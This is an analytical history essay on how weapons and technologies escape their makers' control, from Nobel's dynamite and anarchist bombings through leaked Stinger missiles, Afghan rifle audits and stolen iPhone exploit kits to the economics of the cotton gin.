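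In the spring of 1868, Alfred Nobel travelled around Britain with a suitcase full of dynamite and gave demonstrations, mostly in mining districts. Lundström reports in *Alfred Nobel's dynamite companies* that within ten years Nobel had a stake in 16 explosives factories in 14 countries. His company in Spain succeeded from the start because the country's mines were expanding. In Germany, no patent protected dynamite for most of the 1870s, and eight other companies were soon making it. German firms also competed with Nobel's British company in Britain, which drove prices down. Imitators eventually produced as many as 125 varieties of dynamite. Even if Nobel had wanted to choose who bought dynamite, he could not have done so for long.

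### Bombs before and after dynamite

Some radicals had wanted such a weapon before Nobel invented it. In 1853 the German revolutionary Karl Heinzen complained that governments owned all the gun foundries and powder mills, and urged radicals to devise a missile that one man could throw into a crowd of hundreds. Five years later the Italian nationalist Felice Orsini and his accomplices threw three homemade bombs at the carriage of Napoleon III outside the Paris Opera. The emperor survived, but the bombs killed eight people and wounded 156.

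Orsini also relied on civilian suppliers for his bombs, though they contained no dynamite. Crossland (2021), in *Radical Warfare's First "Superweapon"*, traces the casings to a Birmingham engineer with no known experience of making munitions. One of the plotters bought chemicals at a London pharmacy. When a café owner asked about the casings, the plotter said they were parts of an invention for making gas.

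Small groups were already using bombs, and dynamite made the bombs much more powerful. In March 1881 the Russian revolutionary group Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will") killed Tsar Alexander II with a dynamite bomb that exploded on impact, as Orsini's had. The Conversation's *The first bomb disposal expert* describes how the Fenians, Irish nationalists with a base in the United States, attacked public buildings, barracks and underground stations in Britain from 1881 to 1885. In 1920 a bomb on Wall Street killed between 30 and 40 people. Orsini's older design also stayed in use, and in 1893 an anarchist used it at the Barcelona opera house, killing 20 people according to Overland, an Australian magazine, or at least 30 according to Crossland.

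These attacks killed fewer people than the fear they caused would suggest. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, counts at least 160 people killed by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, and about 500 injured. Both figures include victims of guns and daggers. Jensen also counts seven monarchs and heads of state or government killed by anarchists or former anarchists between 1894 and 1912. The killers used blades and pistols. In Russia, some 4,000 people died in political murders in 1906 and 1907 alone, but this was during and after a revolution, when the state had partly lost control.

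By Jensen's figures, anarchists with dynamite can account for only a tiny part of the deaths claimed in the abstract of *Power to the People* (Cronin 2020), the main modern study of the subject. The abstract states that dynamite and the AK-47 rifle each inadvertently spurred movements that "killed millions".

### Britain's law of 1883

British law had treated explosives mainly as a cause of accidents. Until 1883, anyone could keep 15 pounds of dynamite. Sir William Harcourt, the Home Secretary, told the Commons that ten conspirators could therefore lawfully hold 150 pounds between them, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. When an MP asked whether criminals had bought dynamite from dealers, Harcourt replied that the fault of the law was precisely that nobody knew how people got it.

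On the evening of 9 April 1883, after the police had uncovered a Fenian plot, both Houses of Parliament passed the *Explosive Substances Act 1883*. The Spectator's *News of the Week* records that royal assent followed the next morning. Causing an explosion likely to endanger life carried a maximum sentence of penal servitude for life, even if nobody was hurt. A person who had explosives in suspicious circumstances could get 14 years unless he could show that his purpose was lawful. The Act's definition of "explosive substance" included any material for making an explosive.

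That definition brought dual-use goods into the criminal law. Lord Salisbury, the Conservative leader in the Lords, attacked it for covering sulphuric acid, alcohol, sawdust and photographers' silver nitrate. He called the bill panic legislation and said that an emergency might justify a temporary law but not a permanent one. The Lord Chancellor answered, according to Hansard, that if the police could not act against people who held the ingredients, "there might as well be no Bill at all". To protect innocent owners, the bill required reasonable suspicion and the Attorney General's consent for a prosecution. The Lord Chancellor also defended making the law permanent, because this conspiracy might pass but the explosives would remain easy to make, move and use.

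Both men had a point. A law that covered only finished bombs would have applied too late, but extending it to ingredients meant it had to depend on how their owner intended to use them. British prosecutors still use the Act.

New regulations also required anyone who stored dynamite or kept it for private use to get a free certificate from the police or magistrates. By May an MP was suggesting that sales of explosives in some mining districts had halved. Harcourt replied that almost all the complaints came from manufacturers, not from the people who used explosives.

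The new law could do little about dynamite from abroad. In February 1884 a bomb exploded at Victoria Station in London. Two days later a cloakroom clerk at Charing Cross Station opened a portmanteau that was oddly heavy on one side and found about 20 pounds of dynamite and a clockwork device that had misfired. According to Hansard, Harcourt identified the explosive as Atlas Powder, which came from America and was not made, sold or used in Britain. The Fenians could carry dynamite in luggage, as Nobel had when he toured Britain with his suitcase 16 years earlier.

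It is uncertain how much such laws reduced bombing. Hammes reports that regulation succeeded in Europe, while attacks in the loosely regulated United States continued until the country dealt with the social grievances behind them. Jensen's dates don't fit this account neatly, because Germany, Austria and Belgium passed explosives laws between 1884 and 1886, before the much more violent 1890s. Britain largely escaped anarchist attacks in the 1890s, but Jensen gives much of the credit to stable institutions, a very large trade union movement and good detective work.

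### Did bombers buy from the nearest factory?

Cronin and her research assistants compiled databases of political violence going back to the nineteenth century. Hammes reports that Cronin found the vast majority of 1,291 bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Stiles (2023), in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, gives the distance for Europe as 200 miles and concludes that attackers used dynamite made and sold fairly close by.

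The conclusion may be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it because 150 miles is a long way. A circle with that radius covers about 71,000 square miles, and one with a 200-mile radius is larger than Italy. The German Empire was only about three times the size of the smaller circle, and by around 1880 it had at least nine dynamite companies. A bomber who picked a German town at random would probably have been within 150 miles of a factory.

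Factories and bombings may also both have clustered near cities. Nobel built his first factory ten kilometres from the centre of Stockholm, his German one outside Hamburg and his American one in New Jersey, near New York. Terrorists had separate reasons to choose cities, where rulers, stock exchanges and newspapers were. Newspapers were also more likely to report a bomb in a city than one in a remote district, so the records probably overrepresent city bombings.

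Testing the idea would require comparing where the bombings took place with where people lived. Suppose that 90 per cent of the bombings took place within 150 miles of a factory (invented figures).

| City-dwellers within 150 miles of a factory | Bombings per head near factories, compared with further away |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | the same |
| 45 per cent | 11 times as many |

The factories explain nothing in the first case but might explain a great deal in the second, because 90 per cent of the bombings happened among 45 per cent of the people.

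Even the second result could mislead, because the mines and heavy industry that attracted dynamite factories also had bitter labour disputes. A better test would follow the same towns over time. If bombings rose from two to eight after a factory opened nearby, but from two to six in similar towns without one, the factory could account for at most two of the six extra attacks. Cronin has put her databases online, so other researchers could try this.

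The dynamite in the Fenian bombs crossed the Atlantic, so the distance from Charing Cross to the nearest British factory does not show where it came from. In 1883 the Lord Chancellor also spoke of conspirators manufacturing materials for explosives on a large scale, and people who make their own explosives don't need to live near a factory.

Cronin's broader argument requires only that dynamite was on sale in most places where people wanted to use it for violence. The spread of the industry makes that very likely, whether or not the 150-mile figure is correct.

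### Open and closed innovation

Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* distinguishes between closed and open technological revolutions. In a closed revolution, scientific or military elites can restrict access to important inventions, such as nuclear weapons and radar, because they are expensive, hard to develop and protected by official secrecy. In an open one, inventions spread through ordinary commerce, and professionals, hobbyists and consumers can all buy them and find new uses for them. Cronin places the previous open revolution in the late nineteenth century, with dynamite as a leading case. The present one began taking shape around 1993, when the American government deliberately shared technologies it had paid to develop.

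Cronin also lists what terrorists and insurgents look for in a new weapon. It should be accessible, cheap, simple, effective, and easy to carry and hide. It helps if the weapon also has many uses, works well with other new technologies and makes a powerful symbol. Terrorists and insurgents seldom want the most advanced device, and usually find a surprising use for something common.

Reviewers liked Cronin's book but disagreed about how much its theory explains. *ISSF Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) contains four scholars' views of the book and a reply from Cronin. Deborah Avant, a political scientist, objected that almost everything on the book's list also describes technologies that do a great deal of good, so clumsy regulation could stop the good uses. She also thought Cronin trusted states too much, because new technology helps governments do harm as well. Cronin answered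 that her subject was violence by non-state groups, and that the book does describe abuses by governments.

Avant's first objection also raises a problem for prediction. Bicycles and sewing machines are cheap, simple and common, but they did not start a wave of terrorism. Cronin chose two technologies that had an exceptional effect on political violence, so her list of their qualities cannot show how many other products had the same qualities and stayed harmless. She did examine some failures, such as guncotton and gelignite, which never caught on with violent groups as dynamite had, but these were already explosives. Her list is a rough guide at best for the harder task of picking out the dangerous product from thousands of ordinary ones.

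Randall Law, a historian of terrorism, was the most enthusiastic of the four. He regretted only that Cronin used a standard model that dates modern terrorism from the anarchists and leaves out the Ku Klux Klan and its allies, who ran what he considers the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century. He thought her argument could hold without the model. But lynch mobs did not need dynamite, so his example limits what one can claim about its role.

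Whether a technology is open or closed can also change. The Soviet government kept the AK-47 secret at first, and it spread around the world only after a later government reversed that policy and began to share the rifle with allies.

### Hobby drones

Small drones were an open technology from the start. American supermarkets sell them, and a beginner can fly a modern quadcopter because it keeps itself level in the air, much as dynamite allowed an ordinary miner to handle nitroglycerine. Cronin describes students at the University of Virginia who 3D-printed a plastic drone and navigated it with an Android phone. The drone took about thirty hours to make and cost less than $2,500.

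People had thought of arming small drones before anyone did it on a large scale. In the 1990s some military writers imagined swarms of them. In 2011 American authorities charged Rezwan Ferdaus, a Massachusetts man with a background in physics, with plotting to bomb the Pentagon using a remote-controlled model aeroplane. When one of her reviewers brought up the case, Cronin conceded that armed quadcopters were "not that new, after all".

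The Islamic State regularly used drones in war. In 2017 it flew both shop-bought and homemade drones against Iraqi forces, including 70 missions in one 24-hour period. According to Hammes, this almost stopped the Iraqis from moving. They could only fire small arms at the drones, with little success.

A small drone cannot carry much, but it can do great damage if it ignites explosives stored at the target. According to Hammes, Ukrainian separatists used small drones between 2015 and 2017 to drop thermite grenades, which burn at very high temperatures, on four Ukrainian ammunition depots. He writes that the fires destroyed hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition.

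After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies adopted the method, starting with shop-bought quadcopters. Their suppliers later built millions of small attack drones, many from the same sorts of parts hobbyists use. Mexican drug cartels have also dropped explosives from commercial drones on rivals, soldiers and villages.

Jennifer Spindel, another of Cronin's reviewers, pointed out that Nobel collected no information about the groups that used his dynamite, whereas drones made by the Chinese company DJI sent location data back to the manufacturer whenever somebody launched them. The American military stopped using DJI drones in 2017. A seller who can see where its product goes has a chance, as Nobel did not, to notice misuse, but it also gains information about innocent customers.

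People who thought about this danger beforehand were partly right. By Cronin's account, most experts believed that terrorists were conservative and would keep to guns and bombs. They were right that attackers would keep using ordinary explosives, since the drones mostly carried grenades and the like, but they missed the change in how attackers could deliver them. Cronin expected terrorists to use drones more, though the Islamic State had already shown how by the time her book appeared. Some of her more exotic warnings were less accurate. Stiles mentions one about tiny robots that would behave like mosquitoes and infect an enemy's bloodstream, but no group is known to have used such robots.

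Her larger mistake, which Hammes shared, was to write about cheap drones mainly as a way for insurgents and terrorists to challenge states. Within three years, national armies were using far more of them than any terrorist group ever had. Avant complained in 2021 that the theory paid too little attention to states, and this now looks right. The history of dynamite may have encouraged the mistake. Artillery officers had found dynamite too violent and unstable for their guns, so the small groups that made bombs with it were ahead of the armies of their day. Drones suited armies well, and armies could buy many more of them than small groups could.

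## How do states lose control of weapons they paid for?

Anyone with enough money can buy a hobby drone, but a government that pays for anti-aircraft missiles or hacking tools can decide who gets them. It usually has inventories, export rules and secrecy laws to back up its decision. Such weapons still reach unintended users, and control tends to fail at one of these points:

- The supplier passes the weapons to an ally, and the ally decides who receives them.
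- Officials keep such poor records that nobody would notice a theft.
- The people who receive the weapons sell them.
- The army that receives them collapses, and its enemies take over the stores.
- Somebody with authorised access steals them.
- An opponent captures a weapon, or observes it in use, and copies it.

### Stingers in Afghanistan

The Stinger is an American anti-aircraft missile that one soldier can carry and fire from the shoulder. In the 1980s the United States was arming the mujahideen, the Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet army. The guerrillas feared Soviet helicopters more than any other weapon. *The Cobra and the Mongoose* (Kunkle, 2023) recounts that the CIA and Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, both hesitated to send Stingers because they worried that the Soviets would trace the missiles to America, and so to Pakistan. The CIA also worried that the Soviets would learn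 the missile's design, but the Soviets already had it by 1985 from a leaked defence memorandum. The mujahideen first used Stingers in September 1986.

The CIA left the distribution of Stinger missiles to Afghan guerrillas to Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI. The Americans agreed to supply 1,000 to 1,200 missiles a year, along with 250 grip stocks, the reusable part of the launcher. The ISI counted only 187 firings by August 1987. If the first year's missiles all arrived, more than 800 went unused. This was partly because the ISI could train only about twenty men at a time. But many guerrillas were hoarding Stingers, either for a later fight with the Afghan government or because owning one had become a mark of status. In 1987 the CIA nevertheless loosened its restrictions on who got them. "We were handing them out like lollipops," an American intelligence source told the *Washington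 Post* in 1994.

The mujahideen soon began to lose their Stingers. Early in 1987 Soviet special forces ambushed one party near Kandahar and captured four missiles and two grip stocks. Another party strayed into Iran with sixteen missiles, and border guards arrested them. Iran displayed several Stingers at a military parade that September. *Finders Keepers* (Flanagan, 2023), a master's thesis on leaks from American military aid, quotes a Cato Institute study's claim that the mujahideen also sold Stingers to Iran and North Korea, among others. Iran may therefore have got Stingers by both seizure and purchase, and better navigation by the guerrillas would have prevented only the seizure.

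Nobody has a reliable figure for how many Stingers went to Afghanistan. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the office that audits the government for Congress, says only "hundreds". Slate gives 1,000 for the original supply, and RFE/RL (2005) gives 2,000, which is about what two years at Kunkle's rate would produce. Estimates of the number missing also vary. Kunkle gives 300 to 600 for the late 1990s, and an estimate for 2005 is about 200. A person involved in the deals told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that the US Army had bought back 26 after the attacks of September 2001 and that more than 200 were still missing. Rahul Bedi, a correspondent for *Jane's Defence Weekly*, told RFE/RL that all the missiles passed through Pakistan and some may never have left it. Subtracting the missiles fired and recovered from those sent therefore doesn't give the number in Afghan hands.

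### Buying them back

In 1992 *On Stinger Trail*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, called American safeguards over the supply line wholly inadequate. The CIA began buying back Stingers the next year, with a budget of $65 million and help from Pakistani intelligence, mainly because it feared that someone would shoot down an airliner.

Slate reports that this budget was about twice what the original 1,000 missiles had cost, and that the CIA offered $100,000 to $200,000 for each one. At those prices, roughly three to six times the original, the budget could buy 325 to 650 missiles. The most immediate effect was to raise the black-market price of Stingers. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist, told Slate that sellers could use the money to buy cheaper anti-aircraft missiles and other weapons. Kunkle says the programme had very little success, and a former intelligence officer called it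 an abysmal failure.

The offer of cash had one useful side effect. Jim O'Halloran, who edited a Jane's reference work on air defence, told RFE/RL that it had also brought in many shoulder-fired missiles of other kinds. One farmer arrived with a handcart full of them and drove away in an expensive car.

The fear for airliners was reasonable. According to GAO, the State Department estimated in 2003 that shoulder-fired missiles of all makes had hit more than 40 aircraft since the 1970s (evidently civilian ones, given the Soviet losses in Afghanistan) and killed more than 600 people. By 2004 only one attack had occurred outside a conflict zone, at Mombasa in Kenya in 2002, and it missed. American intelligence officials thought terrorist groups might have obtained some of the Afghan Stingers. But by January 2005, after more than three years of American flights in Afghanistan, no Stinger had brought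 down an American aircraft there.

The missiles' age probably explains much of this. Decay probably disabled more of the Afghan Stingers than the CIA bought back. A Stinger needs a working battery, and batteries and other parts deteriorate. Bedi and O'Halloran both doubted that the remaining missiles would work. The Small Arms Survey (2004), a research organisation in Geneva, likewise thought people were overestimating how many portable anti-aircraft missiles existed, how long they lasted and how easy they were to use.

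Like the guerrillas, the American armed services kept poor track of their missiles. GAO's *Inventory Management* (1994) reported that 40 Stingers sent to the Middle East for the Gulf War were missing from the storage sites auditors checked. The services did not know how many handheld missiles they owned because they did not track them by serial number. Ten years later, GAO found that inspectors in one allied country had counted about 30 per cent more Stingers than American records showed. Inspectors opened the cases to look for missiles in some countries but only counted the cases in others.

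### Rifles without records

After the Taliban fell in 2001, the United States equipped a new Afghan army and police force. Two audits of these weapons produced alarming figures that readers often mistook for counts of lost guns.

GAO's *Afghanistan Security* (2009) covered 242,000 weapons that the United States bought and shipped to Afghanistan between December 2004 and June 2008. Officials could not supply serial numbers for about 46,000 of them. GAO estimated from a random sample of the rest that the American command in Kabul had no record of where another 41,000 (give or take 10,000) were or what had happened to them. In total, about 87,000 weapons, or 36 per cent, had incomplete records. The command also lacked reliable records for about 135,000 weapons donated by 21 other countries.

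GAO blamed unclear instructions and a shortage of staff. The Pentagon had rules for tracking its own weapons but had not made clear whether those rules applied to weapons meant for Afghans. Officials also disagreed about when a weapon became Afghan property and they no longer had to count it.

The Center for Public Integrity's *Afghanistan* (2009) reported that 87,000 weapons were "unaccounted for" and that some might have reached anti-American militants. Both statements were defensible, but a reader could easily conclude that all 87,000 were missing. A rifle whose serial number nobody recorded may still be with the soldier it was meant for, but if someone steals it, nobody will know or be able to trace it when it turns up.

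Two other counts show that missing paperwork and missing equipment are only loosely connected. The American command issued 2,410 night-vision devices to the Afghan army and did not start checking on them for 15 months, yet it then found only ten, or 0.4 per cent, unaccounted for. The US Army did much worse with its own property. According to a Pentagon inspector's report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Army listed 174,247 items in Afghanistan as unaccounted for between 2006 and 2010, and had recovered only 23 per cent of them by May 2014.

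The second audit, *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014), came from SIGAR, the special inspector general's office that Congress created to oversee spending on Afghan reconstruction. The Pentagon now had a database of 474,823 serial numbers, but 203,888 of the entries, or 43 per cent, had missing or duplicated information. Duplicates don't mean that guns are missing and, if anything, make the arsenal look larger than it is. Many errors arose because staff had to type data by hand into two separate systems, one for shipments and one for arrivals.

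SIGAR also tried counting actual weapons. At the Afghan army's main depot, 551 weapons in the inventory book did not match the physical count. Inspectors found no discrepancies among the weapons they could check at two police sites, although one site had no inventory list to check against.

SIGAR's more worrying finding concerned weapons whose paperwork was in order. By November 2013 the Afghan forces had over 112,000 more weapons than they officially needed, including 83,184 AK-47s. The army no longer required these rifles because the Pentagon and the Afghan defence ministry had decided, some time after 2010, that it should use only NATO-standard weapons. Nobody had arranged to return or destroy the rifles, and Pentagon officials told SIGAR that they had no authority to take them back. SIGAR warned that insurgents might get them.

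This warning was much closer to specific foresight than a general fear that some guns will always leak. It gave the type and number of weapons and identified the army that held them, seven years before that army collapsed.

### The arsenal the Taliban captured

Before 2021 the Taliban had some American rifles, but probably not many. *Illicit Weapons in Afghanistan*, by Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, reports that American-made guns were 3 per cent of the weapons it documented. The share was 7 per cent among guns seized before the Taliban's last offensive, excluding those made in small workshops. The investigators recorded whatever they could get access to, so these shares are only a rough guide.

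In August 2021 the Afghan government fell and the Taliban took over its weapons stores. Many pilots flew their aircraft to neighbouring countries, but most of the small arms stayed behind. For *Calculable Losses?*, Schroeder (2024) obtained a Pentagon report on what was left. The Pentagon had bought 427,015 small arms and light weapons for Afghanistan since 2005, and it estimated that nearly three-quarters of them, a little under 320,000, were still in the country in March 2022. It had low confidence in one of its main sources and thought the real stocks were smaller.

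SIGAR had counted about 465,000 weapons delivered by 2013, more than the Pentagon's total for the whole period to 2021. Schroeder suggests that officials may have later removed duplicate entries. If so, some of the weapons recorded as missing in earlier years were only duplicates in the records.

Schroeder notes that $80 billion was the whole cost of military aid, including training and salaries, though some American politicians gave it as the value of the American equipment the Taliban had seized. Schroeder also points out that some of the captured weapons came from other countries, which had sent at least 300,000 small arms and light weapons.

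Some of the captured weapons have since been sold. Flanagan quotes a 2022 *Foreign Policy* article by Ruchi Kumar, in which an arms dealer said that most of his recent stock had come from former government forces and that American weapons sold best. Kumar reported that many of these weapons were reaching militant groups across the region. The number is hard to determine because the United States has not published the serial numbers of the weapons it supplied, so an outside investigator who finds an American rifle with a militant group often cannot tell whether it came from Kabul.

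Flanagan argues that American weapons are most likely to leak in what she calls fragmented proxy wars, in which the United States supports a weak state or a loose movement among many armed groups with different aims. Her three cases are Afghanistan in the 1980s, Afghanistan after 2001, and Iraq, where the Islamic State captured enough small arms and ammunition to equip three divisions. All three fit her description, but because weapons leaked in each, they don't show how often similar wars pass without serious leaks. Her example of a conventional proxy war, with two clear sides, is Vietnam, where the South's army collapsed in 1975 and the North captured its American weapons. Her theory concerns leaks to insurgents and terrorists, so this does not refute it, but it shows that an army can collapse and lose its American weapons even in a war with clear sides.

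### Stolen hacking tools

Intelligence agencies also pay for exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software, usually to break into a computer or phone. The best-known leak involved EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows developed by America's National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online. In May, attackers whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers for ransom and disrupted British hospitals. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, so both attacks relied on computers whose owners had not installed it.

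The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of other NSA tools since 2016, before the Shadow Brokers leak. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them by observing an American attack.

A more recent case is Coruna, a kit of iPhone exploits that passed between very different users within a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes three groups that used it in 2025.

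| When in 2025 | Who used the kit | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a commercial surveillance company | Carefully chosen targets |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users visiting Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | Criminals operating from China | Any vulnerable iPhone that visited their fake finance websites |

The range of victims grew as the kit spread to new users. The Chinese group used it to steal financial information, especially from cryptocurrency wallets, which would normally be of little interest to a spy agency. Google says it is unclear how the kit spread, but that there seems to be an active market in second-hand exploits.

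Coruna was already out of date when Google first saw it. It worked only on iPhone software released up to December 2023, and more than a year before the February attack Apple had published an update that stopped it. All three groups were attacking people who had not updated their phones.

### The Williams case

Insiders can supply this market. In October 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian former general manager at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, he used his access to the company's secure network between about 2022 and 2025 to take at least eight components of hacking tools. The company meant to sell them only to the American government and selected allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker that advertises itself as a supplier to customers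 including the Russian government. He signed contracts that promised further payments for follow-on support.

In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million and the price of the tools at up to $4 million. Export controls and checks on customers could not have prevented these sales, because the company had trusted the seller to protect the tools.

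Some people suspect that parts of Coruna came from Williams's thefts, but nobody has established this publicly. The circumstances fit fairly well. The dates overlap, and a Russian broker could explain how suspected Russian spies got the kit. Google found notes in the code written by a native English speaker. The Hacker News (2026) reports that iVerify, a phone security company, saw similarities between Coruna and earlier tools it links to the American government.

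None of this is proof. Native English speakers write software in many countries. Two of Coruna's exploits used flaws that the security company Kaspersky exposed in 2023. Other programmers could study those flaws afterward, so a resemblance to earlier tools doesn't identify the author. The broker theory also doesn't explain how a surveillance company's customer came to have the kit in February 2025. The Justice Department's two statements don't mention Coruna, but this is weak counterevidence because Google didn't publish its findings until a week after the sentencing.

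### Why copying changes the problem

A thief who takes a missile leaves a gap in the stockpile and can fire the missile only once. Ammunition and the small amounts of nuclear material that smugglers have sometimes obtained can also be used only once. But a thief can steal code by copying it, which leaves the original in place, so even the perfect inventory that GAO and SIGAR wanted for Afghan rifles would have shown no tools missing at Williams's employer.

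Someone who sells a stolen exploit can keep a copy, so each sale can add an owner, whereas a missile that changes hands three times still has only one. If one group starts with the exploit and every holder sells it to two new groups in each round, 27 groups have it after three rounds. A buyback would be pointless, since the seller could take the money and keep the weapon.

An AK-47 can last for decades and can't be disabled remotely, but every copy of an exploit stops working on devices that install a fix for the flaw it uses. The agency that owns the exploit can prompt a fix by telling the software's maker about the flaw, as the NSA reportedly did with Microsoft before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. But the fix also disables the agency's own copy, so the agency has a reason to say nothing until it knows that somebody else has one.

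After that, the danger lasts as long as people keep using old software. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes criminals still using Coruna in the autumn of 2026, almost three years after Apple's update. One group bought web traffic from an operation with code running on thousands of sites, which together had 135 million visits a month. The group used that traffic to deliver Coruna and a second leaked kit, DarkSword. The researchers did not say how many phones the group infected. *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (AppleInsider, 2026) cites iVerify's latest report, in which criminals accounted for most of the advanced iPhone spyware the company detected. iVerify sells protection against such attacks, and its customers may not be typical.

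On 30 November 2026 WhatsApp announced that over the coming weeks it would require everyone with a vulnerable iPhone to update iOS. WhatsApp did not name the malware behind the decision, but The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) described kits such as Coruna and DarkSword as the likely cause.

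## Why do trade tools change things far from trade?

A trade tool can change the lives of people who never go near it, whereas a stolen missile or hacking tool does its damage where somebody uses it. In the nineteenth century, the cotton gin helped determine where enslaved Americans lived. In the twentieth, container shipping, which began as a haulier's scheme to avoid traffic jams, helped empty the docks of Manhattan.

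The connection in both cases was cost. Most goods have to be grown or made, prepared and transported before they reach a buyer. When one of these steps becomes much cheaper, the finished article becomes cheaper too, and people buy more of it. Each extra unit still has to go through the other steps, so demand rises for whatever those steps need, such as land, fuel or labour. In time people also reorganise. A farmer changes crops or a factory owner moves, because the old arrangement made sense only at the old cost.

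### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a bale of fibre takes two hours to grow and pick and five hours to clean, and an hour's work costs $1. A bale then costs $7, and people buy 100 bales a year. A machine cuts the cleaning to one hour, which lowers the cost to $3 (ignoring the price of the machine). The result depends on how many more bales people want at the lower price.

| | Before the machine | After, if sales rise to 400 bales | After, if sales rise to 150 bales |
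|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of growing and picking | 200 | 800 | 300 |
| Hours of cleaning | 500 | 400 | 150 |
| Total hours | 700 | 1,200 | 450 |

The machine does not change how picking is done, but in both cases pickers have more work and cleaners have less, even when sales quadruple.

Now suppose buyers would take 400 bales at $3, but there are only enough workers for 500 hours of growing and picking, which yields 250 bales. If buyers will pay $5 a bale for that quantity, each bale brings in $2 more than it costs, and growers will bid against each other for workers until an hour of growing and picking costs $2 instead of $1. The gain from the machine goes to whoever controls the scarce labour. Free workers would receive it as wages, but where slavery is legal, the slave owner receives it, and the people he owns become more valuable as property.

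The same reasoning applies whether an invention makes it cheaper to clean a fibre, lift a crate or, with the Atlantic telegraph, send a message. Inventors usually understand the step they are improving very well, but have much less reason to study the other steps.

### The cotton gin

The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from the seeds, is a tool of production rather than trade, but it is probably the best-known case of one cheaper step changing all the others.

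Roller gins, which squeeze the fibre through a narrow gap and leave the seeds behind, had existed in Asia for centuries. They worked well on long-staple cotton, which has smooth seeds but grew only in a few places along the southern American coast. Short-staple cotton would grow across much of the South, but its fuzzy seeds clung to the fibre. In 1793 Eli Whitney, a recent Yale graduate staying on a Georgia plantation, designed a gin for short-staple cotton. Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War*, whose title is ironic, describes how wire teeth on a turning cylinder dragged the cotton through narrow slits, which sheared off the seeds, and a rotating brush then swept the fibre from the teeth.

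Whitney estimated that his gin multiplied a worker's output by fifty. Commonplace calls this an exaggeration but adds that even a tenth of it would have been significant. That would be a fivefold improvement, the same as in the invented example.

American cotton output grew sixty-fold between 1800 and 1860, according to *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010). *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) gives a growth rate of 6.6 per cent a year, which implies something closer to fifty-fold. It also puts the growth of the enslaved population at 2.4 per cent a year from 1804, which means the population nearly quadrupled by 1860. The price of a male slave of prime working age rose by 1.9 per cent a year after inflation, and so almost tripled, while the real price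 of cotton fell by about a quarter. One would expect this if field labour had become the scarce input.

Cotton had a clearer effect on where enslaved people had to live than on how many there were. The United States banned the import of slaves from 1808, so most of the later growth in the enslaved population came from births, many of which would have happened whatever the planters grew. In 1810 the old seaboard states grew 95 per cent of the country's short-staple cotton, but by 1860 they grew less than 24 per cent. In both years a slave in the newer western states produced roughly twice as much cotton as one in the east, which, as Olmstead and Rhode note, gave owners a strong incentive to send people west. Historians usually connect the cotton gin with the internal slave trade and the violent seizure of Indigenous land, although Bisno (2026), in *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum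 US South*, says very few of them have studied the machine itself.

### How much credit does the gin deserve?

In her 2003 book *Inventing the Cotton Gin*, the historian of technology Angela Lakwete objects that scholars overlooked the gins that came before Eli Whitney's, as well as those of other American mechanics, and used the machine to explain the South's eventual defeat. In the familiar account, cotton could not flourish in the South until Whitney solved the problem of the seeds. A teacher of American history who reviewed the book found this account in all five textbooks on the office shelf.

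Some of the familiar account began as a legal argument. Other makers soon copied Whitney's gin and improved it by replacing the wire teeth with circular saws. When Whitney and his partner Phineas Miller sued over their patent, Miller told the court that cotton could never have succeeded in much of the South without Whitney's invention. The judge largely agreed and repeated the claim in his decision. Miller may have believed it, but he was also trying to win sympathy for himself and Whitney, who had made very little money from the gin.

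Planters had alternatives to Whitney's gin. In 1788 Joseph Eve designed a roller gin that fed itself, and some farmers later used it on short-staple cotton. Whitney's machine tended to tear the fibre, which made it harder to spin, so many planters kept their roller gins. According to Lakwete, the change from roller to saw gins took place between 1796 and 1830. Commonplace points out that the United States had become Britain's largest supplier of cotton by 1802, before Whitney's gin could have made much difference, and concludes that demand from British mills mattered far more than any method of ginning.

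The argument from 1802 is not very strong, because the machine had been invented nine years earlier and, by the essay's own account, people had rushed to copy it. A step can also hold back production by being expensive, even if it is not impossible. But the slow change from roller to saw gins suggests that planters could manage without a Whitney gin for some time.

Once planters could clean cotton cheaply, picking limited how much they could grow. In the early 1820s workers could pick only half to three-quarters of the acreage they could plant and cultivate. Olmstead and Rhode collected 704,800 daily picking records for about 6,200 enslaved people on 142 plantations. Between 1801 and 1862 the average amount a person picked in a day rose from about 28 pounds to 114. The amount still tripled after adjusting for changes in the size and make-up of the workforce, the season and the region.

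They attribute most of this increase to better seed. In 1806 Walter Burling, a Mississippi planter, brought seeds home from Mexico City, and his neighbours and their successors spent decades adapting the plants and crossing them with local varieties. The new cotton had large bolls that were easier to pick, and more of the picked weight was usable fibre. One Mississippi planter thought the improved seed was almost as important as the gin.

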